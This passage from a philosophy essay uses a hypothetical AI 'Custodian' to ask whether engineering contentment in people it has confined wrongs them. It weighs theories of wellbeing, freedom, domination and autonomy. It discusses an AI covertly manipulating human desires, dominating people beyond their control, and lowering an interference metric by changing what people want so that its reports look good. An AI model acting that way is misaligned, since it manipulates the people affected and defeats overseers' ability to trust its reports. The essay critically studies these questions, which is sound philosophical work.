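Parfit would also count what a resident would have preferred in the life she didn't get. He compares an evening at a party with an evening reading *King Lear*. If you would be glad afterward of either choice, but much gladder to have read the play, then reading it gives you the better evening. By the same reasoning, if a resident would have been mildly glad to live on the coast but is overjoyed to live in the valley, the valley is better for her. But a Custodian that controls how glad people are can make whatever life it gives them count as the better one.

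A stricter desire satisfactionist could deny that people benefit from acquiring new desires that are then satisfied. The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished satisfying the desires people already have from giving them desires that will be satisfied, and thought only the first was worth aiming at. On this view, the injections do the addict no good, and the residents' new love of the valley does not make up for losing the coast. But the view seems to imply that introducing a friend to a hobby she will come to love does not in itself benefit her. It also has to explain why expelling the residents would be bad for them now that they want to stay.

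### The same desire with a different history

On Barry's view, a desire's history matters only in determining whether the desire is new, and a drifted desire is as new as an installed one. History doesn't matter at all in hedonism, the theories that add up satisfied desires, or Forrester's weighted version. In the tenth year, the residents in custodian engineering and custodian drift feel the same, want the same things and have them, so none of these views gives a reason to rate that year lower in custodian engineering.

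Apart from objective lists, the exception comes from desires people have about their own minds. Parfit describes a version of desire satisfactionism, the Success Theory, that counts all of a person's desires about her own life. On this theory, if she strongly wants not to be deceived, deception is bad for her even if she never discovers it. The landlady is also worse off if she cares about the privacy of her diary.

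Most of the residents presumably want nobody to tamper with their minds. The Custodian changed their wish to leave but may have left this one intact. If so, a resident in a case of custodian engineering is worse off by her own standards without knowing it, whereas drift does not frustrate that wish.

The Custodian could avoid this by removing that desire as well, unless a desire still counts after the person no longer has it. Heathwood discusses a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. His old desire seems irrelevant. People's wishes about their own remains are different, because they want others to respect those wishes after they die and no longer want anything. A wish not to be brainwashed into contentment looks more like a wish about one's remains, since hardly anyone who has it means it to stop counting once brainwashing has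 removed it.

Some philosophers would also discount any desire that a person did not form autonomously. On this view, the valleys would differ if engineering undermines autonomy and drift does not.

### Whether adaptation itself is the trouble

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the examples are troubling. On his view, even if people's preferences have shrunk to fit their options in both Custodian valleys, that can't be what makes either valley bad.

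One way to test whether adapting to the valley makes someone worse off is to imagine two neighbors there who both want to stay. One gave up on the coast after the pass closed, and the other has never wanted to live anywhere else. Their days, friendships and opportunities are the same. If the valley is a poor place to spend a life, it is poor for both of them because of what it lacks. If it is a good place, the neighbor who adapted doesn't seem to be missing anything the other has.

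*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) answers Dorsey by arguing that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive mistake in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. A resident who once wanted the coast for the sake of adventure might now say that the valley offers plenty of adventure, meaning that she has tried growing a new kind of bean. If she came to her preference this way, she made a mistake that her neighbor did not. Showing that her life is worse would take a further argument. The mistake is also specific to drift, in which people have to persuade themselves to want something else. Someone given a new desire overnight through the water supply needn't have reasoned at all.

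Dorsey's argument leaves open whether the adapted neighbor lost anything by adapting. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo distinguishes two times at which we can judge a preference that adapts through a life-changing experience. Once the person has changed, what she now prefers can be better for her than the alternatives. But before the change, a different experience that didn't require her to adapt might have been better for her. Terlazzo argues that both can be true on most widely defended theories of well-being.

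A resident of the valley may be right to dread the closing of the pass and also right, ten years later, to think that moving to the coast would be bad for her. Her contentment is then a good reason not to force her to move there, but it is not evidence that the Custodian did her no harm by closing the pass, because that harm has to be judged from her position on the day the pass closed.

### What people could lose together

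All these theories apply to one life at a time. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger think this leaves out part of the harm. They describe humanity as a shared resource, made up of ideals about what people are and should become, which each generation inherits, revises and passes on. A person remains human and worthy of respect whatever anyone does to her, but she can lose access to this inheritance, as they think enslaved people did.

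Frischmann and Selinger extend Nozick's thought experiment from a machine that people plug into to one that covers the whole planet. Their machine is a network of sensors and automated systems that gives everyone the greatest possible happiness at the lowest social cost. Nobody chooses to enter it, because there is nowhere else to live. Such a system would engineer people's tastes and beliefs along with their surroundings, since the easiest way to make billions of people happy is to get them to expect very little. It might instead produce a world of happy sages, if refined pleasures added enough happiness to justify teaching people to enjoy them. Frischmann and Selinger object to both outcomes, because the system would decide what people become.

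Peter Singer, a leading utilitarian philosopher, disagreed when presented with the case. He called himself "a sufficiently hardcore hedonist" to regard democracy as only a means, and said optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more.

Frischmann and Selinger appeal to pluralism in reply. People reasonably disagree about what a good life is, so a decent world leaves room for them to try different ones and learn from the results. They add that a majority vote for the machine would not justify it. If we defer to people's choices because we think they can choose freely, it would be wrong to deny their descendants the same freedom.

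This kind of loss need not reduce any resident's welfare. If the whole species lived in the valley and everyone wanted the same thing, no one would be left to show what it was like to want something else. The loss would be small if only a few thousand people lived there and billions lived elsewhere.

This objection doesn't apply neatly to engineering, however. Drift would probably leave more variety, because some people disparage the coast, some resign themselves and a few keep complaining. But in the four valleys, we assume that everyone ends up wanting to stay, whether through drift or engineering. An engineer could also install variety, giving one family a passion for astronomy and the next a passion for cheesemaking. Frischmann and Selinger would still object that someone else had decided who would love what, but that objection is about who controls people's lives, and it would hold even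 if the shared inheritance were as rich as ever.

### Contentment or extinction

A Custodian might defend itself by saying that its people would otherwise be extinct. The theories rank the two outcomes differently, and the ranking depends partly on whether extinction means killing the people who are alive or having no new ones born.

Adding up pleasure or satisfied desires usually favors contented captivity over extinction, since an extinct population has neither. Forrester's weighting does too, at least when the weights are positive. The woman in the desire machine scores 2, which is well below 3.6 but above zero.

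Barry's view gives less support to carrying on. For people already alive, death would frustrate desires they have now, such as seeing their children grow up. But creating future people in order to satisfy them would be another way of creating desires in order to satisfy them. The philosopher Christoph Fehige goes further, holding that a frustrated desire is bad for a person and that satisfying it only prevents that harm. Even a perfectly satisfied life is then no better for someone than never having been born, and a single lasting frustration makes it worse. On his view, a Custodian that engineers people from birth to want only what they get makes them neither better nor worse off than if they had never been born.

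| Theory | Drift or engineering, if the final desires are the same | Contented captivity or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Equal once people are content, but engineering skips the painful years | Captivity, if pleasure outweighs pain |
| Sum of satisfied and frustrated desires | Equal once people are content, but engineering skips years of frustration | Captivity, if satisfaction outweighs frustration |
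| Global preferences | Equal, unless people want nobody to tamper with their minds | Whichever people prefer for their lives as a whole |
| Desires weighted by fittingness | Equal | Captivity, if the weights are positive |
| Objective list | Engineering is worse, if manipulation is on the list | Captivity, if knowledge, love and the rest outweigh the lost liberty |
| Fehige's view | Engineering is better, because it leaves fewer desires frustrated | For people not yet born, extinction is never worse |

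Duration complicates the comparison. Parfit asks whether he would rather have fifty superb years or an endless life that is barely worth living. If a superb year is worth 100 and a drab one is worth 1, the drab life has the greater total after 5,000 years. Parfit thinks the fifty years would still be the better life, and rejects theories that simply add up the value of each year. Someone who agrees might extend this to the species and prefer a few more free centuries followed by extinction to a million years in the valley. The step from one life to many is disputable, because the people in the later centuries would be different people, and if the species ended early they would have no life at all rather than a shorter and better one.

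An objective-list theorist has more reason to prefer the valley than the desire machine, because the valley's residents still raise children, learn things and love one another. Parfit also mentions a combined view, on which people benefit when they both have such goods and strongly want them. The residents seem to meet both conditions. People who had come out of the machine and never attempted anything again would have strong desires but few of these goods.

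Frischmann and Selinger admit that the choice might be very hard if the only options were their machine and the world exactly as it is, but they deny that those are the only options. The Custodian's rule is even easier to defend when compared with extinction, but that comparison clears the Custodian of harm only if extinction was the real alternative to closing the pass. It could have been if people who reached the coast would have built something that killed everyone. In custodian drift, however, the Custodian closed the pass to keep people away from its machinery, and a fence would probably have been enough.

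## What domination already explains

People can live well without being free. Even if the residents in the custodian engineering case have good lives, a critic can object that a ruler they don't control has confined them and treated them as it liked. If that objection covers everything wrong with the case, engineering their contentment is not a separate wrong. Whether the objection covers everything depends partly on whether changing what people want can change how free they are.

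### The prisoner who wants to stay

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He called this a mistake and corrected it in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). If freedom meant only that nobody stops you from doing what you want, a prisoner could become free by coming to want to stay in his cell, and his jailer could free him by conditioning him not to want to leave. Berlin accepted that people who learn to want only what they can get may become happier or safer, but denied that they become freer.

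On the corrected view, a person's freedom depends on how many options she has and what they lead to, whether or not she wants to take them. A prisoner who loves his cell is therefore no freer than one who hates it. Berlin had already hinted at this in the lecture, where he compared people who give up any desire that a tyrant could frustrate to someone who deals with a wounded leg by cutting it off. He called their doctrine a sublime form of sour grapes.

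The Custodian therefore can't claim that it freed the residents by making them want to stay. But Berlin's argument gives no reason to object to installing that desire, because the pass is just as closed afterward. By his measure, the residents are equally unfree in custodian drift and custodian engineering. In the landslide valleys they don't lack political liberty, since Berlin thought that only other people could take it away, and the visitor who installs the desire to stay doesn't block any way out.

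### Pettit's doorkeeper

Pettit extends the argument to a cell door with a keeper who decides whether to unlock it. A prisoner who can't stop wanting to leave might instead flatter the keeper into leaving the door open. Pettit argues that if nobody becomes free by adapting to a closed door, nobody becomes free by winning the favor of whoever controls it. The prisoner is more comfortable but still lives under someone else's power. He is free only if the door is open and no keeper can close it at will.

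The two halves of this parallel are not equally strong, because the flatterer can leave and the contented prisoner can't. Berlin could say that flattery makes a prisoner somewhat freer but contentment doesn't. Liberals can also explain what the flatterer lacks. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer point out that someone who can leave only by flattering the keeper is not free both to leave and to keep her opinion of him to herself. Jonah Goldwater argues more broadly that the standard examples of unfreedom without interference do contain interference, so liberals can explain them without Pettit's theory.

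Both sides of this dispute agree that the residents are not free to leave, because the Custodian has actually closed the pass. They disagree about the choices that the Custodian could control but leaves alone, such as whom to marry and what to plant. Unlike Pettit, a liberal can call the residents free in these matters.

### Measuring unfreedom by expected interference

Someone might reply to both arguments that what matters is how often people are likely to run into interference. To measure this, for each option we multiply the chance that a person will try it by the chance that someone will block her if she does, then add up the results. Pettit objects that this sum can fall without anyone becoming freer.

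Suppose the Custodian's guards at the pass turn back only nine in ten of the residents who try to leave, and nobody stops a resident from staying. If a resident has a 0.8 chance of trying to leave, her expected interference is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.72. The table shows how this invented figure changes if she adapts to the valley or charms the guards.

| Situation | Chance that she tries to leave | Chance that guards block her if she tries | Expected interference |
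|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| She comes to want to stay | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| She charms the guards | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

When she comes to want to stay, the sum drops to a sixteenth, although the guards are as strict as ever. The Custodian could get the same drop by relaxing the guards, but it would have to let through about 94% of those who tried to leave.

The sum is the same whether her desire drifted or the Custodian installed it. But a ruler that can install desires can lower the sum on purpose. If its designers had told the Custodian to minimize interference, it would have the same incentive to change people as the assistant in the ten evenings. After changing them, it could truthfully report that its guards rarely had to stop anyone.

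The obvious fix is to ignore how likely she is to try and measure only her chance of being blocked *if she tries*. That chance is 0.9 both before and after she adapts, which matches Berlin's point about the locked door. Pettit would say that this measure still understates the guards' power. A resident who charms the guards lowers her chance of being blocked to 0.1, so the measure counts her as nearly free, even though they could raise it back to 0.9 whenever they tired of her.

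### A friendly ruler and an all-powerful God

Sparrow applies Pettit's view to superintelligent AI and considers several ways a friendly one might rule without dominating us. It might interfere only when this served our interests, but it would still be a dictator, however good its intentions. It might ask us what we wanted and listen to our deliberations. Sparrow finds some merit in this, because a government compatible with its citizens' liberty has to justify itself in terms they accept. But citizens who remain unconvinced must also be able to stop the government and, in the last resort, overthrow it. The residents have no such power over a Custodian.

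Designers might try to guarantee the AI's good will by building it so that it never wants to harm us and never wants to change. Sparrow replies that we would still be at its mercy as long as it could harm us if it wanted to. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it relies on a situation the guarantee rules out, and he admits that such a case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He thinks only an AI that *could not* act against our interests would leave us free. He doubts that anyone could build one, or that a machine so limited in what it could want would count as an agent.

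Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test. Free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People under a superintelligence would have reason to pander to it, as dogs do to their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. But the test directly shows only whether people *feel* dominated. As Sparrow notes, it shows whether they *are* dominated only if they tend to judge their relationships accurately. A Custodian that could install a love of the valley could presumably also install ease in its own presence. The residents might then look into its cameras calmly while still being dominated. Their installed ease would spare them the fear and servility that usually make domination unpleasant, but it would also remove the signs by which they might have recognized their position.

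In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. As Luck presents it, the argument is that we should want to be free, and so should not want anything to dominate us. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us, and a friendly superintelligence could do so. Therefore we should not want one to exist. Luck then imagines a God at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI, who may never have intervened in the world. God's goodness doesn't give us control over God's power, nobody can overthrow God, and we can't look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right about the AI, it seems we should also hope that God doesn't exist.

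Many people want God to exist, including some who don't believe in God. Luck argues that if the argument is valid, they must reject one of its premises. He also questions Sparrow's doubt about limited agents. Most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents. Philosophers typically don't think God's inability to want anything immoral prevents God from being an agent either.

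The parallel with God challenges Sparrow's argument but doesn't refute it. Someone who would rather not live under any all-powerful being, however good, can accept that his conclusion applies to God too. And those who would welcome living under God may do so because they believe God is perfectly good, which nobody has reason to expect of a Custodian.

Luck's comparison also helps in judging engineering. Suppose a believer is glad to live under a God who could control her every choice but leaves her alone, and she doesn't object to being in his power. She then learns that God closed the pass and then made her love the valley. If she would object to the second act as well as the first, she is objecting to something other than God's power over her, which she had already accepted.

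### The God Machine

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a ruler called the God Machine, an all-knowing computer that can change people's minds. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) explains that it does so only when someone is about to do something significantly immoral. A would-be murderer finds that he no longer intends to kill anyone. People who never form such intentions live exactly as they would have without the machine.

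In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu argue that the machine would leave people extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the limits it imposes. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate, includes an earlier version of their defense. They say that the law already forbids serious crimes, so the machine would only make impossible what people were not free to do, and that the absence of victims outweighs any loss.

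The comparison with law is imperfect because someone facing a legal penalty can still decide to break the law. People have sometimes been right to do so, for example when they hid fugitives from a murderous regime. If the machine is wrong about what is immoral, no one can act against its judgment. The philosopher John Harris objected that people need the "freedom to fall". On Pugh's reading of Harris, the losses include responsibility for how things turn out, since the good act will happen whether or not people choose it. In *Enharrisment* (2016), Persson and Savulescu grant that the God Machine undermines freedom and say it therefore isn't a moral enhancement in their sense.

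The republican objection is that the machine reduces the freedom even of people it never interferes with. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow compares these people to slaves whose kindly master lets them do as they please for now. The techniques that stop a murderer could also control anyone's motives for any purpose. Sparrow concludes that by removing the freedom to fall, the machine takes away all of its subjects' freedom.

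Persson and Savulescu count the things people can still do, while Sparrow asks whose permission they need, so both can be right. But the word "altogether" makes Sparrow's argument hard to use against engineering. If people have no freedom left once the machine exists, nothing it does later can reduce their freedom further. They would be equally unfree whether it stopped one murder a century or gave everyone a passion for valley life. Pettit avoids this result by letting domination vary with the ease and severity of the possible interference and the range of choices it affects. A republican can also count actual interference as a further loss, beyond the one caused by the power to interfere.

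In any case, the defense of the God Machine doesn't carry over to the valley. The machine protects people from murderers, but a resident who walks to the coast harms no one, and the Custodian is only guarding its machinery here. And while the machine only cancels an intention when someone is about to act on it, the Custodian gives people a lasting desire that affects how they see their homes and plan their lives.

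### Do contented subjects show a ruler's power?

The sociologist Steven Lukes thought that power over people's desires was greater than power over their actions. *Power* (Lukes, 2005), an expanded edition of his 1974 book, describes the dispute that led him to this view. In 1958 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that writers who believed in an American ruling elite had not properly tested the idea. He wanted them to find important decisions on which the supposed elite disagreed with other groups, and to check whether it regularly got its way. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people also keep some questions from ever coming up for decision. But under pressure from critics, they accepted that researchers who could observe no conflict, open or hidden, had to presume that the consensus was genuine.

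Lukes asked why they should presume this, when power might have secured the consent and so prevented the conflict from arising. He suggested that it is "the supreme exercise of power" to get other people to have the desires you want them to have. He added that this doesn't require anything as extreme as *Brave New World*, because control over information and upbringing can do much to shape what people want.

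By both Dahl's test and expected interference, the Custodian looks less powerful after it installs a desire to stay in the residents, though only a very powerful ruler could do that. On the day the pass closes, the residents want to leave and the Custodian wants them to stay, so Dahl's test detects its power when it wins. A week later, the Custodian has made them want to stay, and the test has no disagreement left to measure.

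Lukes's view raises the opposite danger, that an observer may attribute any contentment to a ruler's influence. He discusses the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who doubted that delusions could last on a mass scale and thought that workers went along with capitalism because they gained something from it. Lukes also reviews the historian Charles Tilly's list of reasons why subordinates comply. For instance, they may get enough in return, lack the means to rebel, or be resisting in ways that nobody notices. Lukes agrees with Tilly that several of these reasons usually operate together.

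The valley's residents lack the means to leave, which would be enough to keep them there even if they wanted to go. Human rulers need a good deal of cooperation from the people they rule, so shaping people's desires can decide whether a regime survives. The Custodian would have the residents' obedience even if they hated it, so although making them want to stay is a remarkable exercise of power, it isn't especially useful to the Custodian.

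In the third chapter of *Sour grapes*, Elster replies that Lukes's remark is ambiguous. It might mean that rulers deliberately produce desires in their subjects, or only that the subjects have desires that happen to suit their rulers. Resignation usually suits rulers, but that doesn't show that they caused it, since subjects often produce it themselves, as the fox did. Elster also doubts that rulers can usually create such attitudes deliberately. He doesn't excuse the rulers, however, and observes that people who invent a justification for their own oppression did not create the oppression itself.

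Custodian drift fits Elster's description. The Custodian closes the pass for its own reasons and gains a quieter population, but it would be wrong to infer from the residents' contentment that it had manipulated their minds. It is responsible for closing the pass and perhaps for failing to foresee what would follow. In custodian engineering, by contrast, Lukes is plainly right, since the Custodian chose the desire and installed it. Elster doubts that rulers can do this, but his doubt rests on what human rulers have managed with sermons, schools and propaganda, which is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

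The evening broadcasts that gradually stopped featuring ships are harder to classify. The Custodian didn't intend the change in what people wanted, but it did more than benefit from that change, because the ratings connected the benefit to the choice of programs. Elster accepts that a benefit can explain its own cause when a mechanism like this connects them, but complains that social theorists often assume such a mechanism without finding one.

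### Having power and using it

Pettit and Sparrow mainly discuss what it is like to be in someone's power, while Lukes and Elster argue about one way of using that power. A complaint against the Custodian could be about its power over the residents, what it did to their options, or what it did to their desires.

Pettit defines domination as exposure to power, which continues even while the ruler does nothing. A ruler uses power on options when it closes a road, charges people to use it, or threatens those who do. It uses power on desires when it influences what people want. These uses differ in what the ruler acts on, but they can have the same result because options and desires can affect each other, as drift shows.

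Pugh discusses an example that separates them, from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. The state treats Alex, a violent young man, with the Ludovico technique, a form of aversion therapy that makes him sick whenever he is about to hurt someone, so that he can't go through with it. Pugh points out that Alex still decides to be violent and is only unable to act, though readers often say that the treatment removes his freedom to choose. A revised technique might instead change his feelings so that he never made the decision. In the valley, the Custodian could put something in the water that made people violently ill at the top of the pass, or something that made them love their homes. Both would keep people in the valley, but those who became ill would know that something was stopping them.

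The table applies these distinctions to the four valleys and adds a fifth, the idle visitor. In this case, a landslide closes the pass while a visitor with the same equipment and skill as the departed engineer is in the valley. He considers using the equipment, decides against it, and dies that night. His power ends with him, as the engineer's did, and the residents come, through drift, to want to stay.

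| Case | Exposure to uncontrolled power | Use of power on options | Use of power on desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian drift | Lasting | The Custodian closes the pass | None |
| Custodian engineering | Lasting | The Custodian closes the pass | The Custodian installs the desire to stay |
| Natural drift | None | None | None |
| The departed engineer | One day | None | The visitor installs the desire to stay |
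| The idle visitor | One day | None | None |

Exposure explains why residents of either Custodian valley have a complaint that nobody in natural drift has. They would still have it if the Custodian reopened the pass tomorrow but could close it again. Exposure can't explain why residents would have more to complain about in custodian engineering than in custodian drift, because they are equally exposed in both.

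### Engineering as domination in use

A republican can accept all this and still deny that engineering is a separate kind of wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit counts the non-rational shaping of people's beliefs or desires as a form of interference. Putting a compound in the water supply clearly qualifies, and the residents have no control over it. The Custodian's power was already objectionable partly because it could do such things, and now it has done one. Similarly, a slave whose master reads his letters has more to complain about than one whose master could read them but doesn't, and explaining the difference doesn't require a new theory of freedom. On this view, custodian engineering is worse than custodian drift because it involves more uncontrolled interference.

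The republican can also explain why changing people's desires seems worse than most other interference. For Pettit, power stops being arbitrary when the people under it can effectively contest decisions that don't serve their interests. People who have lost the wish to leave will not contest the closure of the pass, so engineering their desires undermines the means by which they might have controlled their ruler. This seems to explain well what was wrong with the education Mill described, because the women who did object to men's power went on to petition Parliament, and petitions can eventually change the law.

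This explanation works less well for the Custodian, because the residents had little control for engineering to destroy. However angry they were, they could never have removed the Custodian or forced it to listen. They could plead with it, and engineering takes away their reason to plead, which is a loss if the Custodian might have given in. But the more complete a ruler's power already is, the less of the wrong in engineering this explains.

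The definition of interference also causes trouble. The narrower one, in Pettit's *Domination and Subordination*, concerns people's options and their understanding of them, and a suitable compound need not change either. After the installation, the residents have the same options as the day before and the same true beliefs about the pass and the coast. On that definition, the Custodian interfered when it closed the pass but not when it installed the desire. To count engineering as interference, the republican needs the broader definition from 1997, which lists the shaping of desires separately. It can't be on the list because it closes off the coast, since the coast was already closed. If it is there because treating people that way is wrong, the theory of domination relies on that wrong without explaining it.

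A master who reads his slave's letters is exercising his power as a master, but he is also violating the slave's privacy, just as a stranger who opened them would be. An act can therefore be both an exercise of domination and a more specific wrong. Describing engineering as an exercise of domination doesn't settle whether it is also a more specific wrong.

### Testing the claim on the departed engineer

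The case of the departed engineer removes the Custodian and leaves only the installed desire. A republican who follows Pettit can say that the engineer dominated the residents for one day and used his power once, and that the wrong ended when he died, though its effects did not. This is consistent, and it avoids the odd claim that a dead man still rules the valley. If he had spent the day destroying a footbridge, the residents would still be without a bridge ten years later, but nobody would say they were living under his power. So the fact that an installed desire lasts is not, by itself, evidence of anything beyond a past act of interference.

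The idle visitor had the same power over residents as the departed engineer, for the same length of time, and they end up with the same desire to stay. Their complaint against him is slight at most, and most people would probably say they have none. So if the engineer's residents have a serious complaint, their day of exposure to his power can't be the reason. The republican has to appeal to his use of that power on their desires. On this test, the claim that engineering is *only* domination in use depends almost entirely on the use.

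The republican can still reasonably reply that control matters even here. If the residents had known the pass was closed for good, had invited the visitor to relieve their longing, and could have stopped him at any moment, he would hardly have wronged them. Sparrow likewise allows that people who use drugs to change their own motives may increase their autonomy, and he compares them to Ulysses arranging in advance to resist the Sirens. If giving the residents control removes the wrong, perhaps the wrong was their lack of control.

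But permission has this effect on many wrongs. Taking a neighbor's ladder isn't theft if she agrees to lend it. We don't conclude that theft is only a form of domination, because it also violates her ownership of the ladder. The case of the invited visitor shows that the wrong of engineering depends on acting without the residents' permission. It doesn't show that all acts done without permission wrong people in the same way, or that drugging the residents into loving the valley is the same kind of wrong as destroying their footbridge.

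Sparrow has an argument that applies even to the departed engineer, because it doesn't depend on lasting power. In his reply to Savulescu and Persson, he draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to contrast moral education with biomedical manipulation. Someone who educates a child works mostly through language and owes her reasons that she should accept, even if she is too young to ask for them. The child may one day answer back and change the teacher's mind. But if someone alters her motives with a drug, they are using a technique on an object, and nothing in the procedure requires them to consider more than whether it works. Sparrow thinks this difference matters to her freedom even if the lesson and the drug leave her brain in the same state.

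The contrast is too neat for many actual upbringings. The sleep lessons in *Brave New World* consist entirely of words, and nobody there owes the children reasons. But the contrast does give the residents in the departed engineer case a complaint about how he treated them that day, which his death doesn't cancel. If he had destroyed a footbridge instead, he would have blocked their way but left them to make up their own minds about it. Sparrow asks whether the choices of people whose motives someone else has altered are really their own or reflect another's will. A resident who found the broken equipment might ask this about her wish to stay.

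## Whether an engineered desire is the person's own

A resident who finds the broken equipment and works out what it did will learn that a stranger gave her the wish to stay. She will probably still have the wish. Her doubt about it concerns autonomy, and Enoch distinguishes two meanings of that word. A person is sovereign over a matter if she has the final say on it. She has "nonalienation" if what happens in her life reflects her own deep commitments. If the pass reopened, the resident would be sovereign over whether to leave, but she can't be sure that the commitment she would be deciding by is her own.

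A desire can be a person's own even if it has an outside cause. Parents, friends and the weather help cause nearly everything people want, so a test that excluded every desire with an outside cause would be useless. An account of autonomy therefore has to either ignore causes or explain which ones matter.

### Endorsing the desire

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she endorses having it and acting on it, however she came to have it. On his view, the reluctant gamblers on Parkinson's drugs and Parfit's regretful addict act on desires that aren't their own.

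The residents of all four valleys pass this test, since they are glad to love the valley. But an engineer can produce that gladness too. Suppose the Custodian's compound gives a woman the wish to stay but doesn't change her belief that everyone should see the world. She despises her wish, so by Frankfurt's test it isn't her own. The Custodian then gives her a second compound, which makes her proud to be a homebody. Now she passes, though only because the Custodian has tampered with her again. If the test also required her to approve of her pride, the Custodian could produce that approval with a third compound.

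Enoch objects to Frankfurt's view with a human case. A woman in a conservative community goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this, is glad that she prefers it, and has no rebellious desires. Enoch thinks this harmony makes her less autonomous. A defender of Frankfurt could answer that no part of her objects, so nobody is overruling her. Enoch would accept that answer only as a last resort, because it implies that oppression does not damage autonomy if it is thorough enough.

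### Accepting the desire's history

John Christman, another philosopher of autonomy, looked at how the person acquired the desire. On his 1991 version, it matters whether she would accept that process on reflection. Someone can therefore be glad to love the valley and still have a desire that isn't her own, because she would be horrified to hear about the compound.

Applying this test to the valleys means guessing how people would react. After the landslide, a resident who learns that she simply got used to the valley will probably accept that. In custodian drift, she learns that she got used to it because the Custodian had locked her in. She might accept the adjustment and resent only being locked in, or she might reject both. In the two engineered valleys, most people would surely object. Some might react like a couple who learn that a friend brought them together with a lie, and who deplore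 the lie but wouldn't undo it. They want to keep what they have but don't accept how they got it, which is what Christman's test is about.

The Custodian could get around this test as well, by making people so easygoing about where their desires come from that they wouldn't mind learning about the compound. Christman could reply that reflection counts only if nobody has tampered with it. That is reasonable, but it requires distinguishing tampering from education, which is the kind of question the test was supposed to answer. Enoch adds that the hungry woman could pass too, and that Christman comes close to admitting it.

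### Influences that depend on being hidden

For Colburn, an influence is covert if it works only while the person is unaware of it, whether or not anyone approves of it. A fox who realized that he despised the grapes only because they were too high would find it hard to go on despising them. This kind of drift is covert, so the preference it produces isn't autonomous, whether a landslide or the Custodian closed the pass, but other kinds may differ. A resident who gave up on the coast because wanting it made her miserable can know this without wanting it again, so her preference may be autonomous even if her scornful neighbor's isn't.

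Engineering also varies in whether it depends on secrecy. The evening broadcasts would probably lose some of their effect on anyone who learned why they never showed ships, so their influence is covert. A compound might work just as well on people who knew about it, as brain stimulation did on Mr. B. If the Custodian kept such a compound secret anyway, its influence wouldn't be covert on a strict reading of Colburn's definition. To cover all secret engineering, the definition would have to include any hidden influence, even if it would work without being hidden.

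Even then, the Custodian could pass the test by putting up a sign. Suppose the residents' only source of water is a well, and a sign there explains that the water makes everyone who drinks it love the valley. The residents read the sign, protest, drink, and are content within a week. They know exactly why they want to stay, but it is hard to believe that the sign made the desire theirs.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use Colburn's account to explain why AI systems shouldn't change people's preferences by subliminal means. They think the account also rules out induced addiction, but Parfit's addict knows where his craving came from. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, say that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening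 and understand how it works. That claim fits the notice at the well better, where the problem seems to be that the residents didn't give permission.

### Injustice in the desire's history

Enoch concludes that whether a desire is autonomous doesn't depend on what the person wants. Suppose someone wants something bad, and other people use unjust means to make him want something better. Nothing is wrong with what he now wants, but Enoch thinks the desire still has what philosophers call an autonomy deficit. The Custodian therefore can't show that the residents' desire is their own by showing that the valley is a good place to live. A strange desire can also be autonomous. A woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a society where nobody expected it of her.

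Enoch's criterion is that a preference lacks autonomy if an injustice to the person who holds it helped cause it in an appropriate way. This doesn't disqualify the preference of La Fontaine's fox, because nobody wronged him by letting grapes grow on a high trellis. In Enoch's version of the story, the grapes belong to the fox and he can easily reach them, but Aesop takes them away because he needs a fable. If the fox now comes to prefer going without grapes, that preference isn't autonomous. He is no longer the author of his own life, because Aesop's wrongdoing has shaped what he wants.

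Several qualifications affect the valleys:

- The injustice must normally be to the person whose preference it is.
- It counts even if something more important outweighed it. If the Custodian could prove that closing the pass averted a disaster, this might justify the closure, but it wouldn't make the resulting desires autonomous.
- Autonomy comes in degrees. A preference has less of it the more serious the injustice was and the larger the part it played.
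- A preference free of injustice can still fall short in other ways, for instance because it rests on a false belief.

Residents in custodian drift are like Aesop's fox. They were entitled to use the pass, and their preferences changed because the Custodian closed it. Enoch's criterion therefore groups custodian drift with custodian engineering and separates both from natural drift. It also groups the departed engineer's residents with the Custodian's, because the engineer wronged them by altering their minds without permission. So on this criterion, two groups can go through exactly the same change of mind, and only the group that a ruler confined has a compromised desire.

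Since autonomy comes in degrees, the desires in the two Custodian valleys can still differ in how autonomous they are. In custodian drift, the unjust closure was one of several causes, such as people's need to stop longing and their growing attachment to their neighbors. In custodian engineering, the desire is less autonomous because a wrongful act caused it almost entirely.

| Test of whether the desire to stay is a resident's own | Custodian drift | Custodian engineering | Natural drift | The departed engineer |
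|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she endorses having it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christman: she would accept its history | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Colburn: the influence doesn't depend on her ignorance of it | No, if she is like the fox | Only if the method works on people who know about it | No, if she is like the fox | Only if the method works on people who know about it |
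| Enoch: no injustice to her helped to cause it | No | No | Yes | No |

Only Christman's test comes close to separating engineering from drift, and it does so by relying on how people would feel about each.

### Three difficulties in applying the criterion

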